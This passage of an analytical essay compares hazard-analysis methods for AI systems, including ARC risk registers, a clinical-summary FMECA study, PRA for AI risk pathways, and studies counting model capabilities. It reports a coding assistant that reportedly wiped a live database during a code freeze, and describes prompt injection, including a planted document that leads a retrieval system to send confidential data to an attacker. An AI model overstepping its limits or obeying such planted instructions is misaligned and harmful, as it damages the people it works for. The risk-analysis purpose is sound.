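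A minimum likelihood also removes rare catastrophes from the table. Suppose a payment agent could bankrupt its owner, with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2. The analyst would drop that row under either of the paper's thresholds. An analyst following GovTech's guide for developers would instead multiply the two ratings and keep rows that score above 9. This row would stay, with a score of 10, but the analyst would drop it if the likelihood fell to 1.

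### The fact checker

GovTech's guide applies ARC to a system that its staff actually built, an automated fact checker with six agents. The guide uses an older list of capabilities, of which the fact checker has six. The analysts scored 35 risks and kept six of them:

| Unit | Risk | Impact × likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Weak safety training makes prompt injection easier | 4 × 4 = 16 |
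| Tools | Unchecked inputs allow prompt injection | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Conversation | Invented facts | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Internet and search access | Prompt injection from malicious websites | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Internet and search access | Unreliable sources | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| File and data management | Prompt injection from malicious files or data | 4 × 4 = 16 |

Four of the six rows concern prompt injection, but they aren't duplicates. An attacker can reach the agent through the website or the database, and the weak model and the careless tool make either attack easier. A single successful attack could still involve three of the rows, so anyone who added up the scores would count it several times. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that controls often overlap for this reason. An ordinary FMEA would put such an attack in a separate table of common causes.

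After choosing controls, the team listed three main remaining risks: sophisticated prompt injection, poor judgement about sources, and early false information that spreads through later steps of the check. The third closely matches a row that the threshold had removed. The analysts had given "single early mistakes may be propagated and magnified" an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 2, partly because the agents could check each other's work. When reviewing the remaining risks, however, the team judged such errors particularly likely for new or complex claims. It caught this problem only because someone reconsidered a risk that had been excluded based on its score.

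The fact checker and Researcher together have 63 scored rows. All 14 rows with an impact of 4 or 5 also have a likelihood of 4 or 5. Perhaps these systems, which mostly search and write, have no failures that are both severe and rare. Or analysts who think a risk is serious may tend to rate it as likely. Either way, the examples don't show how ARC's threshold handles a rare disaster, which is the hardest case for it.

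### Known failures and missing rows

Since most of the 540 combinations don't make a sensible risk, organisations need a way to choose among them. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only the risks that academic research or industry case studies support. In their own register, a real example or a study backs each entry. This rule keeps the register short and makes it easier to defend to a developer who calls a risk far-fetched.

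It also favours failures that people already know about. GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* illustrates destructive actions with Replit's coding assistant, which reportedly wiped a live database during a freeze on code changes. An analyst could have predicted this failure from the assistant's permission to change databases. The Department of Defense designed its checklist for this kind of prediction.

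The checklist shows what the register leaves out. Suppose the retailer from the earlier examples lets its assistant issue refunds, which gives the assistant ARC's capability for business transactions. The register lists two risks for this capability: transactions that exceed the agent's authority and leaked credentials. The failures below are illustrative.

| Checklist prompt | How refunds could fail | Does either risk cover it? |
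|---|---|---|
| Operates too early | The refund goes out before the goods come back | Only if this breaks an approval rule |
| Fails to operate on time | The refund misses a legal deadline | No |
| Operates intermittently | The assistant answers some requests and skips others | No |
| Fails to stop on time | The customer gets the same refund twice | Only if the total exceeds a limit |
| Loses its output | The assistant records a refund but sends no money | No |
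| Delivers a degraded output | The refund is for the wrong amount, within the limit | No |
| Other | The assistant pays someone it has no authority to pay, or exposes the payment password | Yes |

The register has general entries for unreliable models and misuse of tools, and an experienced analyst could file most of these failures there. But those entries wouldn't prompt her to think of a double refund. The two business risks are about security and authority, which are important, while the failures from the checklist are mostly ordinary mistakes, which a retailer is likely to see first.

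Evidence affects the scores as well as the list. Khoo and colleagues give Researcher a likelihood of 2 for reproducing copyrighted text, because nobody has demonstrated this for agents that summarise many web pages. The impact is 3, so the row fails the threshold only because of its likelihood, and a convincing demonstration could raise that score enough for the row to pass. However, they give controversial content a likelihood of 4 because it's easy to produce, even though they know of no systematic demonstration.

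A well-known incident can push a score the other way. Vibe Coder gets a likelihood of 4 for deleting data because similar tools have done it before, although Khoo and colleagues describe such failures as relatively rare and hard to reproduce. An incident shows that a failure is possible, but estimating how often it happens also requires knowing how many times similar agents worked on a database without deleting it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* uses incident reports that lack such a count only to classify causes, not to calculate rates, which seems the better practice. ARC's likelihood scores are judgements about how easily something could go wrong and shouldn't be read as frequencies.

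GovTech's guide partly addresses this problem. It tells developers that the register may be incomplete and suggests imagining the worst outcome if a capability malfunctioned or someone misused it. A team could also record the plausible combinations it rejected for lack of evidence, with a reason for each, much as the Department of Defense requires for items left out of an analysis. The list for daily use would stay short, and later readers could see what the team had considered.

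Changes to the list of capabilities can also remove rows. An earlier version, GovTech Singapore's *Capabilities*, had 15 entries. The December paper has 13 because it drops reasoning and communication between agents. GovTech Singapore's *Elements of agentic systems* has 12 because it merges conversation with images and sound. The merger changed little, since the two already shared their risks in the paper's register. Dropping reasoning had more effect. The fact checker's table listed two risks under reasoning, harmful overthinking and deceptive behaviour in pursuit of other goals, and neither has its own entry among the 46. An analyst could put deception under "insufficient alignment of LLM behaviour", but she would have to think of that risk herself.

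The register is a useful starting point that its users have to extend. GovTech says in its own introduction that the framework isn't comprehensive, and GovTech Singapore's *For governance teams* allows 6 to 12 months for an organisation to adapt the capabilities, risks and controls to its own industry and technology. Khoo and colleagues write that their procedure ensures a comprehensive understanding of a system's risks, but GovTech's description fits the evidence better.

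### Fourteen failure modes for one function

ARC covers a wide range of agents with about two risks per capability, but *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) examines one function closely. The Geneva team adapted FMECA, the version of FMEA that also ranks failures, to a language model's summaries of clinical records. They describe their framework as the first of its kind for this task.

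A panel of eight experts from different disciplines listed failure modes drawn from published research and brainstorming. They also adapted the usual ratings for occurrence, severity and detectability into five-level scales. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B then used the real records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals to write 36 discharge summaries, which describe a patient's stay in hospital. Reviewers independently marked and rated the failures in each summary over two rounds.

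The final list has 14 failure modes. Agreement between reviewers improved from the first round to the second, reaching moderate to substantial on which failures were present and good on how severe they were and how easily someone would notice them. The reviewers also found the method fairly easy to use, giving it an average of 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted standard usability questionnaire.

The agreement matters because an FMEA is of little use if two competent analysts fill in different tables. ARC has no comparable test, and Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated it empirically. Deciding whether a particular failure was present was not straightforward even in Geneva, where the analysts were checking a type of document that hospitals produce every day. Analysts would probably agree less about whether an agent has planned badly or delegated a task to the wrong colleague,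 because they would have no familiar document to check.

The study is better evidence that reviewers can use the list than that the list is complete. If a failure occurs in 1% of summaries, and the summaries are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in 36 is about 30% (1 − 0.99³⁶). A failure would have to occur in about 8% of summaries for that chance to reach 95%. The true chances are probably lower, because all the records came from only four patients and a problem that arises only with, say, a rare drug might never come up. The literature review and the experts' experience help fill the gap, and so does the record, since a reviewer can compare the summary with it line by line.

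In ARC's register, a discharge summary would fall under conversation and media generation, whose six risks range from legal advice to hateful images. The closest match is invented or inaccurate content, but a summary that omits an allergy fits it poorly, because every sentence in the summary may be true. A hospital that relied on the register alone would have a row for inaccurate content and would still need to work out which kinds of error endanger patients.

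With fourteen failure modes for one function in one setting, the table becomes large when the model has many functions. Suppose it covered 20 functions for text alone, such as summarising, translating and drafting contracts, each in five settings. Those 100 combinations, at 14 failure modes each, would fill 1,400 rows and need 4,200 ratings at three per row. The fifty ways of dividing up coding in the previous section would add another 700 rows, even before accounting for where the code would run.

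The number of distinct failure modes would be smaller, because many would recur. A model that invents a fact in a medical summary can also invent one in a contract. If 10 of the 14 failure modes carried over each time, the first combination would need 14 definitions and each of the other 99 would need four new ones, for a total of 410. But someone who knows the setting would still have to rate every row, because an invented date could be harmless in a film review and fatal in a vaccination record, and a lawyer might catch an error that a tenant would miss.

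This favours detailed tables for particular uses, written by people who know those uses. A hospital knows what a discharge summary is for, who reads it and what the patient's record contains, so it has the specification that a functional FMEA needs. The developer of the underlying model lacks such a specification for most of the settings in which people will use the model. The Geneva method works because the team specified the function first. For the same reason, adding more reviewers can't extend the method to a whole general-purpose model.

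### Sorting failures by where they start

The AI-FMEA in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* instead sorts failures by origin, such as data, models or tools, so it doesn't require a list of capabilities. Its table has the same number of headings however many things the model can do.

The paper pairs these origins with four levels at which a failure can appear. The first is technical components, where a model makes a wrong prediction or a tool stops responding. The second is the operational loop, where individual outputs may look plausible but the agent picks the wrong tool, relies on outdated memory or keeps retrying when it should stop. The third is conduct, where the agent does something it had no authority to do. The fourth is networks of agents and the organisations that run them, where errors can spread or nobody is responsible for stopping them.

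In one example, an assistant for maintenance technicians retrieves an old version of a procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed, because the search worked, the model reported what the search returned, and the technician did as instructed. In ARC, an analyst might classify this as unreliable information from the internet, but the document could just as well come from the company's own files. The AI-FMEA focuses on how the assistant handles old documents and on the missing check before anyone acts on them.

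Sorting failures by origin helps people decide who should fix them. If outdated files caused an error, whoever maintains the files can remove them, whether the assistant was summarising, translating or answering a question. Sorting by capability makes it easier to decide what to allow the assistant to do. For a company with one product, sorting by origin probably involves less repetition, since the same outdated file would otherwise appear in the rows for every capability that uses it.

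Almost any failure will fit under one of the headings, so a complete set of headings is little evidence that anyone has found the failures. A wrong drug dose, a biased job reference and a working computer virus can all come under "model", so the analyst has to know what the model can do before she can list the possible failures under that heading.

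## Tracing harm from a model's general abilities

The developer of a general-purpose model can't know which tools users will connect to it, so she has no list of actions the model is allowed to take to start from. Wisakanto and colleagues start instead from broad abilities, such as deductive reasoning and situational awareness, and trace how each could lead to harm. In their framework, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for AI, assessors follow a chain of events from a first mishap to its final consequences and estimate how likely each step is.

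In a factory, the first mishap is often a broken component. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, the main page of the PRA for AI project's website, suggests some equivalent first mishaps for AI. A hostile user might get past a model's safeguards, fine-tuning might change its behaviour, the model might invent an important fact, or its capabilities might suddenly jump. A jump in capabilities isn't a failure of anything, and an analyst working through the Department of Defense's checklist would be unlikely to think of it.

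### Sixty-one aspects

Wisakanto and colleagues sort the characteristics of an AI system and its surroundings into four categories. The numbers below come from counting the entries in their taxonomy.

| Category | What it covers | Groups | Aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system is able to do | 5 | 32 |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm, such as biology | 1 | 5 |
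| Affordances | Inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act | 1 | 6 |
| Impact domains | Where harm occurs: individuals, society and the biosphere | 3 | 18 |

The taxonomy's five levels are categories, groups, aspects, clusters of hazards and individual hazards. For example, one group of capabilities is "environment interaction", and one of its aspects is "programmatic tool use", which means operating other software through code. An assessor might add a cluster for faulty payments under that aspect and include in it the hazard that a model overcharges a shop's customers.

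The framework's developers have published less of the two lowest levels than of the others. Wisakanto and colleagues describe assessors looking up ready-made clusters and hazards in the workbook, the spreadsheet that guides an assessment. But PRA for AI's roadmap for the workbook lists both levels as upcoming features, and PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* shows only the top three levels. For now, assessors have to work out specific hazards from a named ability largely by themselves.

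Of the 32 capabilities, eight concern reasoning, eight the structure of the system's knowledge, six its agency, five its interaction with the environment and five its engagement with users. Writing code is not on the list, so an assessor would have to cover it under programmatic tool use or knowledge of software and AI engineering. Some entries would make poor units for an FMEA. "Frequency of learning", for instance, is a rate, and it's hard to say what its function is or what would count as its failure.

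The framework also includes nine-level scales for how advanced an ability is. At level 3 of "world model richness", a system accurately simulates the direct consequences of its own outputs, which researchers could test. It's hard to imagine a test for level 8, where the system extends its model of the world into "abstract, transcendent or alternate planes of existence".

Many assessments wouldn't rate individual abilities. Wisakanto and colleagues offer eleven protocols of varying depth, and only the four deepest assess each aspect separately. In the protocol they recommend for a standard assessment, assessors rate the ten groups and use the aspects as prompts. Robot arms, sensors and billing scripts would then share one rating under environment interaction.

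### From tool use to overcharged customers

Wisakanto and colleagues use bottleneck analysis to find hazards. The assessor takes one aspect of the system at a time and asks what would become possible if it reached the highest level plausible for that system while everything else stayed the same. This is meant to reveal thresholds, such as how well a system must coordinate its reasoning before it can deceive people strategically. A weakness of the method is that training often improves several abilities together, so a system with one ability at its maximum and the others unchanged may never exist.

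The assessor considers harm from both competence and incompetence, and the workbook gives examples of each at six levels of severity. For reasoning, the mildest example of harmful competence is a new kind of scam that steals about $20 million in total. A more severe example, of harmful incompetence, is a system whose flawed understanding of cause and effect leads to disastrous decisions at a nuclear power plant. These examples help assessors judge scale but don't indicate which other harms to look for.

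She then builds a risk pathway, a chain of causes from the aspect to the harm. In Wisakanto and colleagues' example, an attacker slips a document with hidden instructions into a collection that an AI system searches for answers. The system later retrieves the document, follows the instructions and forwards confidential data to the attacker. The pathway starts from the system's ability to manage data by itself and ends in harm to people's privacy.

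The same format works for accidents. In the illustrative pathway below, 2,000 retailers use one model to write and run their billing scripts, and a new release of the model misreads a common price format.

| Element of the pathway | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | Programmatic tool use |
| Hazard close to the source | The model runs a billing script that puts the decimal point in the wrong place |
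| Intermediate steps | Retailers' checks miss the error, and payment systems accept the charges |
| Propagation operator | Correlation, because the same error strikes many retailers at once |
| Hazard close to the harm | Overcharges empty thousands of customers' bank accounts |
| Terminal aspect | Individuals' economic circumstances and opportunities |

A propagation operator is a standard way for harm to spread or grow between steps. The framework lists 26 of them, including deliberate misuse and the buildup of small harms over time.

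Next, the assessor estimates how likely each step is, given the steps before it. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula for misuse:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

In the billing example a malfunction takes the place of misuse. The probabilities below are illustrative and cover one year.

| Step | Probability | Assumption to record |
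|---|---|---|
| The model can write and run a billing script | 1 | Tests of the current release carry over to the next |
| A new release misreads a common price format | 0.1 | Earlier releases are a fair guide, although there have been few |
| Retailers' checks miss the error | 0.3 | Most retailers repeat their tests after an update |
| Losses reach $10 million before anyone stops the charges | 0.2 | Customers of 500 retailers lose $20,000 per retailer |

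Multiplying the four gives 0.006, or about 1 in 167. The assessor places this figure in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, one of nine likelihood bands, instead of reporting it as a precise probability. Losses of $10 million just reach the lowest of six severity levels. A standard table then converts the two ratings into a risk level of 3 on a scale from 0 to 9.

Higher severity levels cover wider ranges of deaths. Wisakanto and colleagues start at 21 deaths and multiply by the next Fibonacci number to get each new boundary (in the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the previous two). The first three boundaries are 21, 21 × 34 = 714 and 714 × 55 = 39,270, which they round to 20, 700 and 40,000. The fifth level runs from 3.5 million to 500 million deaths, so one disaster could kill more than a hundred times as many people as another with the same rating.

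For each pathway, the assessor must record the steps, the assumptions and the reasons for them, the quality of the evidence, known uncertainties and possible biases. She also records facts about the whole system, such as its version, its safeguards and the period the assessment covers. Test results can support individual steps. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor can treat this as partial evidence for a step that involves evading the filter, after considering how closely the test matches the scenario.

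She must also say how much the result depends on her critical assumptions. If retailers rarely repeat their tests after an update, the chance of missing the error might be 0.6. The likelihood would then double to about 1 in 83, which falls in the next band and raises the risk level to 4. If all three uncertain probabilities were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the true likelihood could be anywhere from about 1 in 4,500 to 1 in 6, a range that overlaps four of the nine bands.

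### What a pathway adds, and what it leaves to judgement

An ordinary FMEA traces effects as far as the whole system, while a pathway continues to the businesses and people who depend on that system. Each retailer in the example would find a $20,000 billing error in its own FMEA table, far below the lowest level on PRA for AI's severity scale. The larger harm arises because many retailers use the same model, which a developer can see much more easily than any of its customers can. This is the strongest reason for a developer to draw pathways as well as fill in an FMEA table.

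A pathway's arithmetic is also better founded than that of a risk priority number, because it multiplies conditional probabilities rather than ranks, and the product has a clear meaning if the estimates are sound. The pathway replaces the detection rating with a step for each check that might stop the harm, so the assessor has to say who would notice the error and when.

However, the likelihood scale has a gap between 1 in 100 million, where the second-lowest band ends, and 1 in a trillion, where the lowest begins. For a global catastrophe, the second-lowest band gives a risk level of 6 and the lowest gives 0. An assessor who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 1 in a billion could therefore report either a substantial risk or none.

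The assessor must also decide when to stop looking for hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues consider it impossible to list all the ways AI could cause harm, and they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. How many scenarios are enough depends on the aspect, the context and the available information, and assessors must write down why they stopped. A reviewer can then question the decision but has nothing like a bill of materials to check it against.

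The probabilities also depend on judgement, especially for steps that nobody has observed. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting risk levels may not be perfectly reproducible, and that assessors may fixate on the categories and examples they are given. To try to limit these problems, they have teams of assessors make estimates independently and then compare their reasoning where the estimates differ widely. The assessors don't have to agree, and the final score uses the highest estimate remaining after the discussion.

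The report card likewise shows the highest risk level found in each group. This keeps a serious risk from being hidden by an average, but it makes scores hard to compare, because a larger team, or one that writes more scenarios, has more chances to produce a high score. Ten risks at level 5 also produce the same reported level as one, although the workbook separately counts scenarios by likelihood and severity. More generally, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes methods for judging a frontier system's overall risk as underdeveloped, and finds little research on whether traditional ways of combining risks suit such systems.

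Wisakanto and colleagues have published no trial of the workbook and no figures for agreement between assessors. In 2025 they described the spreadsheet as undergoing initial user testing, and PRA for AI listed a detailed case study of a foundation model among its future additions. Experts from high-risk industries reviewed the framework as it developed. They liked how it breaks up complex scenarios and documents uncertainty, and they suggested exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin. Their feedback on the design is useful, but it doesn't show whether two teams would reach similar conclusions about the same model. The Geneva team measured agreement on a much narrower task, and a framework in which people estimate the chance of a social crisis needs such a test even more.

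### Starting from abilities or from risks

*A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes going through abilities more exhaustively. Its author calls it an initial version, estimates that it took 30 to 60 minutes of work, and invites criticism. The post has no worked example, so it is better read as a suggestion than as a tested method.

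The author divides the requirements of any task into knowledge, physical capabilities and cognitive capabilities, and concentrates on the cognitive ones. The author argues that knowledge can't cause harm by itself, that physical capabilities are relatively easy to control and monitor, and that almost any dangerous action takes some thinking. An analyst would start with a taxonomy of 15 to 50 cognitive capabilities and a finite catalogue of risks. For every combination of capabilities, she would ask which risks it might enable, regardless of the knowledge or physical capabilities also required. The number of combinations would be enormous, and the author accepts that the analysis may be intractable.

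Even with enough time, the analyst would have trouble getting informative answers. If she can assume any expertise and any physical access, planning and reasoning together might enable nearly every risk in the catalogue. The same risks would fill the table, and she would learn little about which combinations to worry about. Knowledge can also be dangerous by itself, as when a model can do little more than recall how to make a toxin but its user can do the reasoning. Wisakanto and colleagues' separate category for domain knowledge handles this case better.

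The post's most interesting claim is that starting the analysis from capabilities, as its author prefers, reduces confirmation bias. An analyst who starts with a risk she already believes in, such as an AI-designed pathogen, may look only for abilities that would contribute to it. If she starts with abilities such as planning and persuasion, she has no particular conclusion to defend and can ask, as an attacker might, what these abilities would let her do.

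This is plausible, but the post offers no evidence for it, and the bias could return in other ways. The risks still come from a catalogue, so the analyst may find new routes to known harms but will struggle to find a harm missing from it. When she considers persuasion, she will probably think of fraud and propaganda, because people have written so much about both. Researchers could test the claim fairly easily by giving two teams the same system, asking one to start from abilities and the other from harms, and comparing the hazards they find.

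An analyst who starts from risks can spend her time on the worst harms, and she is more likely to notice causes that have little to do with the model's abilities, such as a payment system that accepts absurd charges. But she won't investigate a harm nobody has thought of.

Wisakanto and colleagues search in both directions, which seems better than using only one. Assessors work forward from abilities, knowledge and affordances, and backward from the impact domains, much as in a fault tree. In the billing example, an assessor could start from customers with empty accounts and ask what might have emptied them. She would find the faulty script, but she might also think of an assistant that wrongly tells customers their payment has failed and asks them to pay again. A forward search from programmatic tool use could easily miss this route, because the assistant never runs any code. A route found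 only in the backward search proves that the forward search was incomplete. Finding no new routes is weaker evidence that it was complete, because the same assessor may overlook the same routes in both directions.

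## Can a list of capabilities be finite?

A search for hazards that starts from a list of capabilities can be no more complete than that list. Khoo and colleagues list 13 capabilities and Wisakanto and colleagues list 32, and both numbers reflect a judgement about how to divide the subject. Measurements of AI systems appear to conflict on how many capabilities there are. Researchers who compare models' test scores find that one to three underlying dimensions account for most of the differences, while those who keep inventing new tasks for a model find thousands of separate capabilities.

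### A few dimensions behind many scores

Psychologists developed factor analysis to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The method assumes that scores depend on a small number of hidden quantities, called factors. For model *i* and test *j*, with *k* factors:

scoreᵢⱼ = λⱼ₁Fᵢ₁ + λⱼ₂Fᵢ₂ + … + λⱼₖFᵢₖ + εᵢⱼ

Each F is the model's level on a factor. Each λ, called a loading, is how strongly the test depends on that factor. The residual, ε, is the part of the score that the factors don't account for. Suppose a model is 1.2 standard deviations above average in reasoning, and a maths test has a loading of 0.8 on reasoning and depends on no other factor. The predicted score is 0.96 standard deviations above average (0.8 × 1.2). If the model scores 0.70 above average, the residual is −0.26.

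Some researchers instead use principal component analysis, which builds weighted sums that capture as much of the variance in scores across models as possible.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed results from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They also found three main dimensions, but labelled them general, reasoning and programming capability.

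Studies from 2026 report one or two. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard from July 2026. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used data from the same leaderboard's operator. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores from many sources and statistically predicted the missing ones.

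| Study | Models | Tests | Dimensions | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 82% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | 3 | About 97% (nearly 80% for the first) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | 2 | Over 90%, in small subsets with no missing scores |

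These dimensions are useful for prediction. Ruan and colleagues used theirs to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, from data on weaker models alone. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks to predict its other scores, with a median error of 3.93 points.

The factors are less useful as a parts list. The two older studies both find three factors, but not the same three. Burnell and colleagues included no programming test among their 27 tasks, so no programming factor could appear, and an FMEA table built on their factors would have no row for writing code. They warn that the results of any factor analysis depend on the tasks included, and that theirs does not account for every ability.

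The number of factors also depends on the rule for keeping them. Zhu keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than expected from random data of the same size. Zhu reports that another team used a looser rule on 60 models and 44 benchmarks and kept eight factors. Zhu then predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from the other eleven benchmarks in the set. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%, so the extra factors that the strict rule discards seem to contain some real information. However, with tree-based prediction methods, which were less accurate on these benchmarks, the average predicted scores better than the three factors did.

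Nobody knows why a single dimension dominates. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post from a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

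The post finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a weak second dimension, on which Anthropic's Claude models score highest. This dimension combines strength in agentic tasks with weakness in vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's known priorities. Other results don't clearly favour either world. In Zhu's data, a model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor, but newer models would be better at most things in both worlds. Kearns (2026) analysed an older leaderboard of open models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* treats the cause of the correlations as an open question.

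The first component's dominance may also vary between generations of models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that its share on four benchmarks fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for models released from late 2024 onwards. The groups had only eight and four models, so this is weak evidence.

An analyst therefore can't infer the number of abilities from the number of factors. Even if the deep explanation were correct, it wouldn't help her, because the table would shrink to one row, "general capability", whose function is to do whatever anyone asks. She couldn't derive a specific failure from that function.

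### Lists that experts draw up in advance

Another way to get a short list is to choose the categories first and then test models against them. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They take their categories from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists built from many factor analyses of human test results. The theory has 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains. Leaving out six physical and sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, gives ten domains for machines:

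- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain counts for 10% of a total score. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights can hide a severe weakness. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage still gets nine points from those two domains, although it can't retain anything new from one session to the next. Systems tested in 2024 and 2025 did have a "jagged" profile, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), with high proficiency in domains that depend on knowledge and critical deficits elsewhere, especially in memory storage. The profile is much more informative than the total for hazard analysis, because a customer-service assistant with no lasting memory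 will fail in ways that its knowledge can't prevent.

A list based on human abilities can also miss failures that are rare in people. Most adults who read a stranger's letter know that its instructions aren't orders from their employer, so psychologists had little reason to give this skill its own domain. Language models often fail to make this distinction. Four of the six main risks in GovTech's fact checker concerned prompt injection, yet none of the ten domains covers knowing whose instructions to follow.

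In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues rate tasks as well as models. They wrote 18 rubrics for what a task demands. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them, including quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, and has GPT-4o rate each test question from 0 to 5 on every scale. Researchers can estimate a system's ability on the same scales and compare it with the demands of a new task to predict whether the system will succeed. If a refund dispute demands level 3 in understanding other minds and the retailer's assistant is at level 1, the assistant will probably handle it badly.

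This list comes closest of the short lists to what an FMEA needs, because it connects an ability to a particular task and gives a reason to expect failure. But it predicts only success or failure, not whether the assistant will insult the customer, overpay her or ignore her. For competence-based hazards, such as writing a fake login page, success is the dangerous outcome. A small number of scales can also produce a very large number of cases. Sixteen scales with six levels each allow 6¹⁶ combinations of demands, or about 2.8 trillion.

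### Skills that multiply

A list of capabilities may be open-ended because models can combine what they have learned. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) argued mathematically that this ability should come with scale. They linked a model's error in predicting text to its competence in basic skills, then used the known relationship between model size and prediction error to work out how that competence grows. They concluded that competence at complex skills, which combine several basic ones, emerges at much the same scale as competence at the basic skills.

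Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, turned the idea into a test. An evaluator picks *k* skills at random from a list of *N* and asks the model for a text that uses all of them, such as irony, a false dilemma and an apology. The number of sets grows roughly as Nᵏ. A list of 100 skills has 161,700 sets of three and about 75 million sets of five. Yu and colleagues point out that even when *k* is modest, the model will very probably have to write something quite different from any text in its training data.

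A finite list may still be possible despite the large number of combinations, because both the theory and the test assume a list of *N* basic skills from which the combinations are formed, much as words are formed from letters. An analyst could put the basic skills in the first column and treat hazards from combinations as a separate problem, though she would first have to decide which skills are basic.

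In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model act as a scientist that invents tasks, gives them to a second model and evaluates the results, rather than starting from a fixed list of skills. They tried this on GPT, Claude and Llama models and report that it revealed thousands of capabilities, as well as failures. In surveys, people largely agreed with the automatic evaluations. The failures are especially useful for an FMEA because they suggest rows a team might not have thought of.

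As with coding, the number of capabilities found depends on how finely someone divides the tasks. If the search stops finding new capabilities, either the list is complete or the model that generates the tasks has stopped producing new kinds of tasks.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a forest, and they can use a method developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. The chance that the next observation is of a new species is roughly the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 5,000 invented tasks each revealed one capability, and 1,000 capabilities had come up exactly once, the next task would have about a one in five chance of revealing a new capability. The estimate assumes that future tasks come from the same source as past ones, so it would apply only to tasks that the scientist model invents, not to everything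 users might ask for.

### How a good prediction can miss a failure

The short list and the long one are compatible because a few dimensions can predict average scores well without revealing which failures a model has. The table below gives illustrative scores for five shopping assistants on five tests. Each assistant's score is the same across the first four tests, and only assistant D does unusually badly at refunds. The predicted scores come from the first principal component of all 25 scores.

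| Assistant | Score on each of the first four tests | Refund score, actual | Refund score, predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 55 | +5 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 63 | +7 |
| D | 80 | 40 | 66 | −26 |
| E | 90 | 90 | 80 | +10 |

This single component accounts for 82% of the variance, about the same as the first dimension in the studies by Ruan and colleagues and by Zhu. It predicts that D will be the second-best assistant at refunds, but D is the worst, and that failure is in the part of the scores that the component leaves out.

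Other failures don't appear even there. Suppose a sixth test checks whether the assistants avoid paying the same refund twice, and all five score 20. The component still accounts for 82% of the variance, because identical scores add no variance. This kind of analysis therefore can't detect a weakness that every model shares, although that may be the most serious kind, since the retailer can't avoid it by switching models.

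A single score can also hide how serious a failure is. Two assistants that each handle 970 of 1,000 refund requests correctly both score 97%, even if one misspells 30 names while the other misspells 29 and once empties the shop's bank account. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies factor models to individual test questions, each with its own residual, so its analysis is closer to particular failures. But someone would still have to read the wrong answers and work out what harm each could do.

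Real predictions have the same limitation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report median errors because a few large misses would dominate an average. A median suits someone deciding which tests to run, but a safety analyst cares most about the large misses. Even the median error of 3.93 points would correspond to about 39 questions on a test of 1,000. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails.

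### Dimensions, names and failure modes

People who call capabilities finite may be making any of three claims:

| Claim | Meaning | Use in an FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many dimensions | A few quantities predict most test scores | Suggests where performance will be weak |
| Finitely many named capabilities | Everything the system can do falls under a heading on a fixed list | Supplies the first column |
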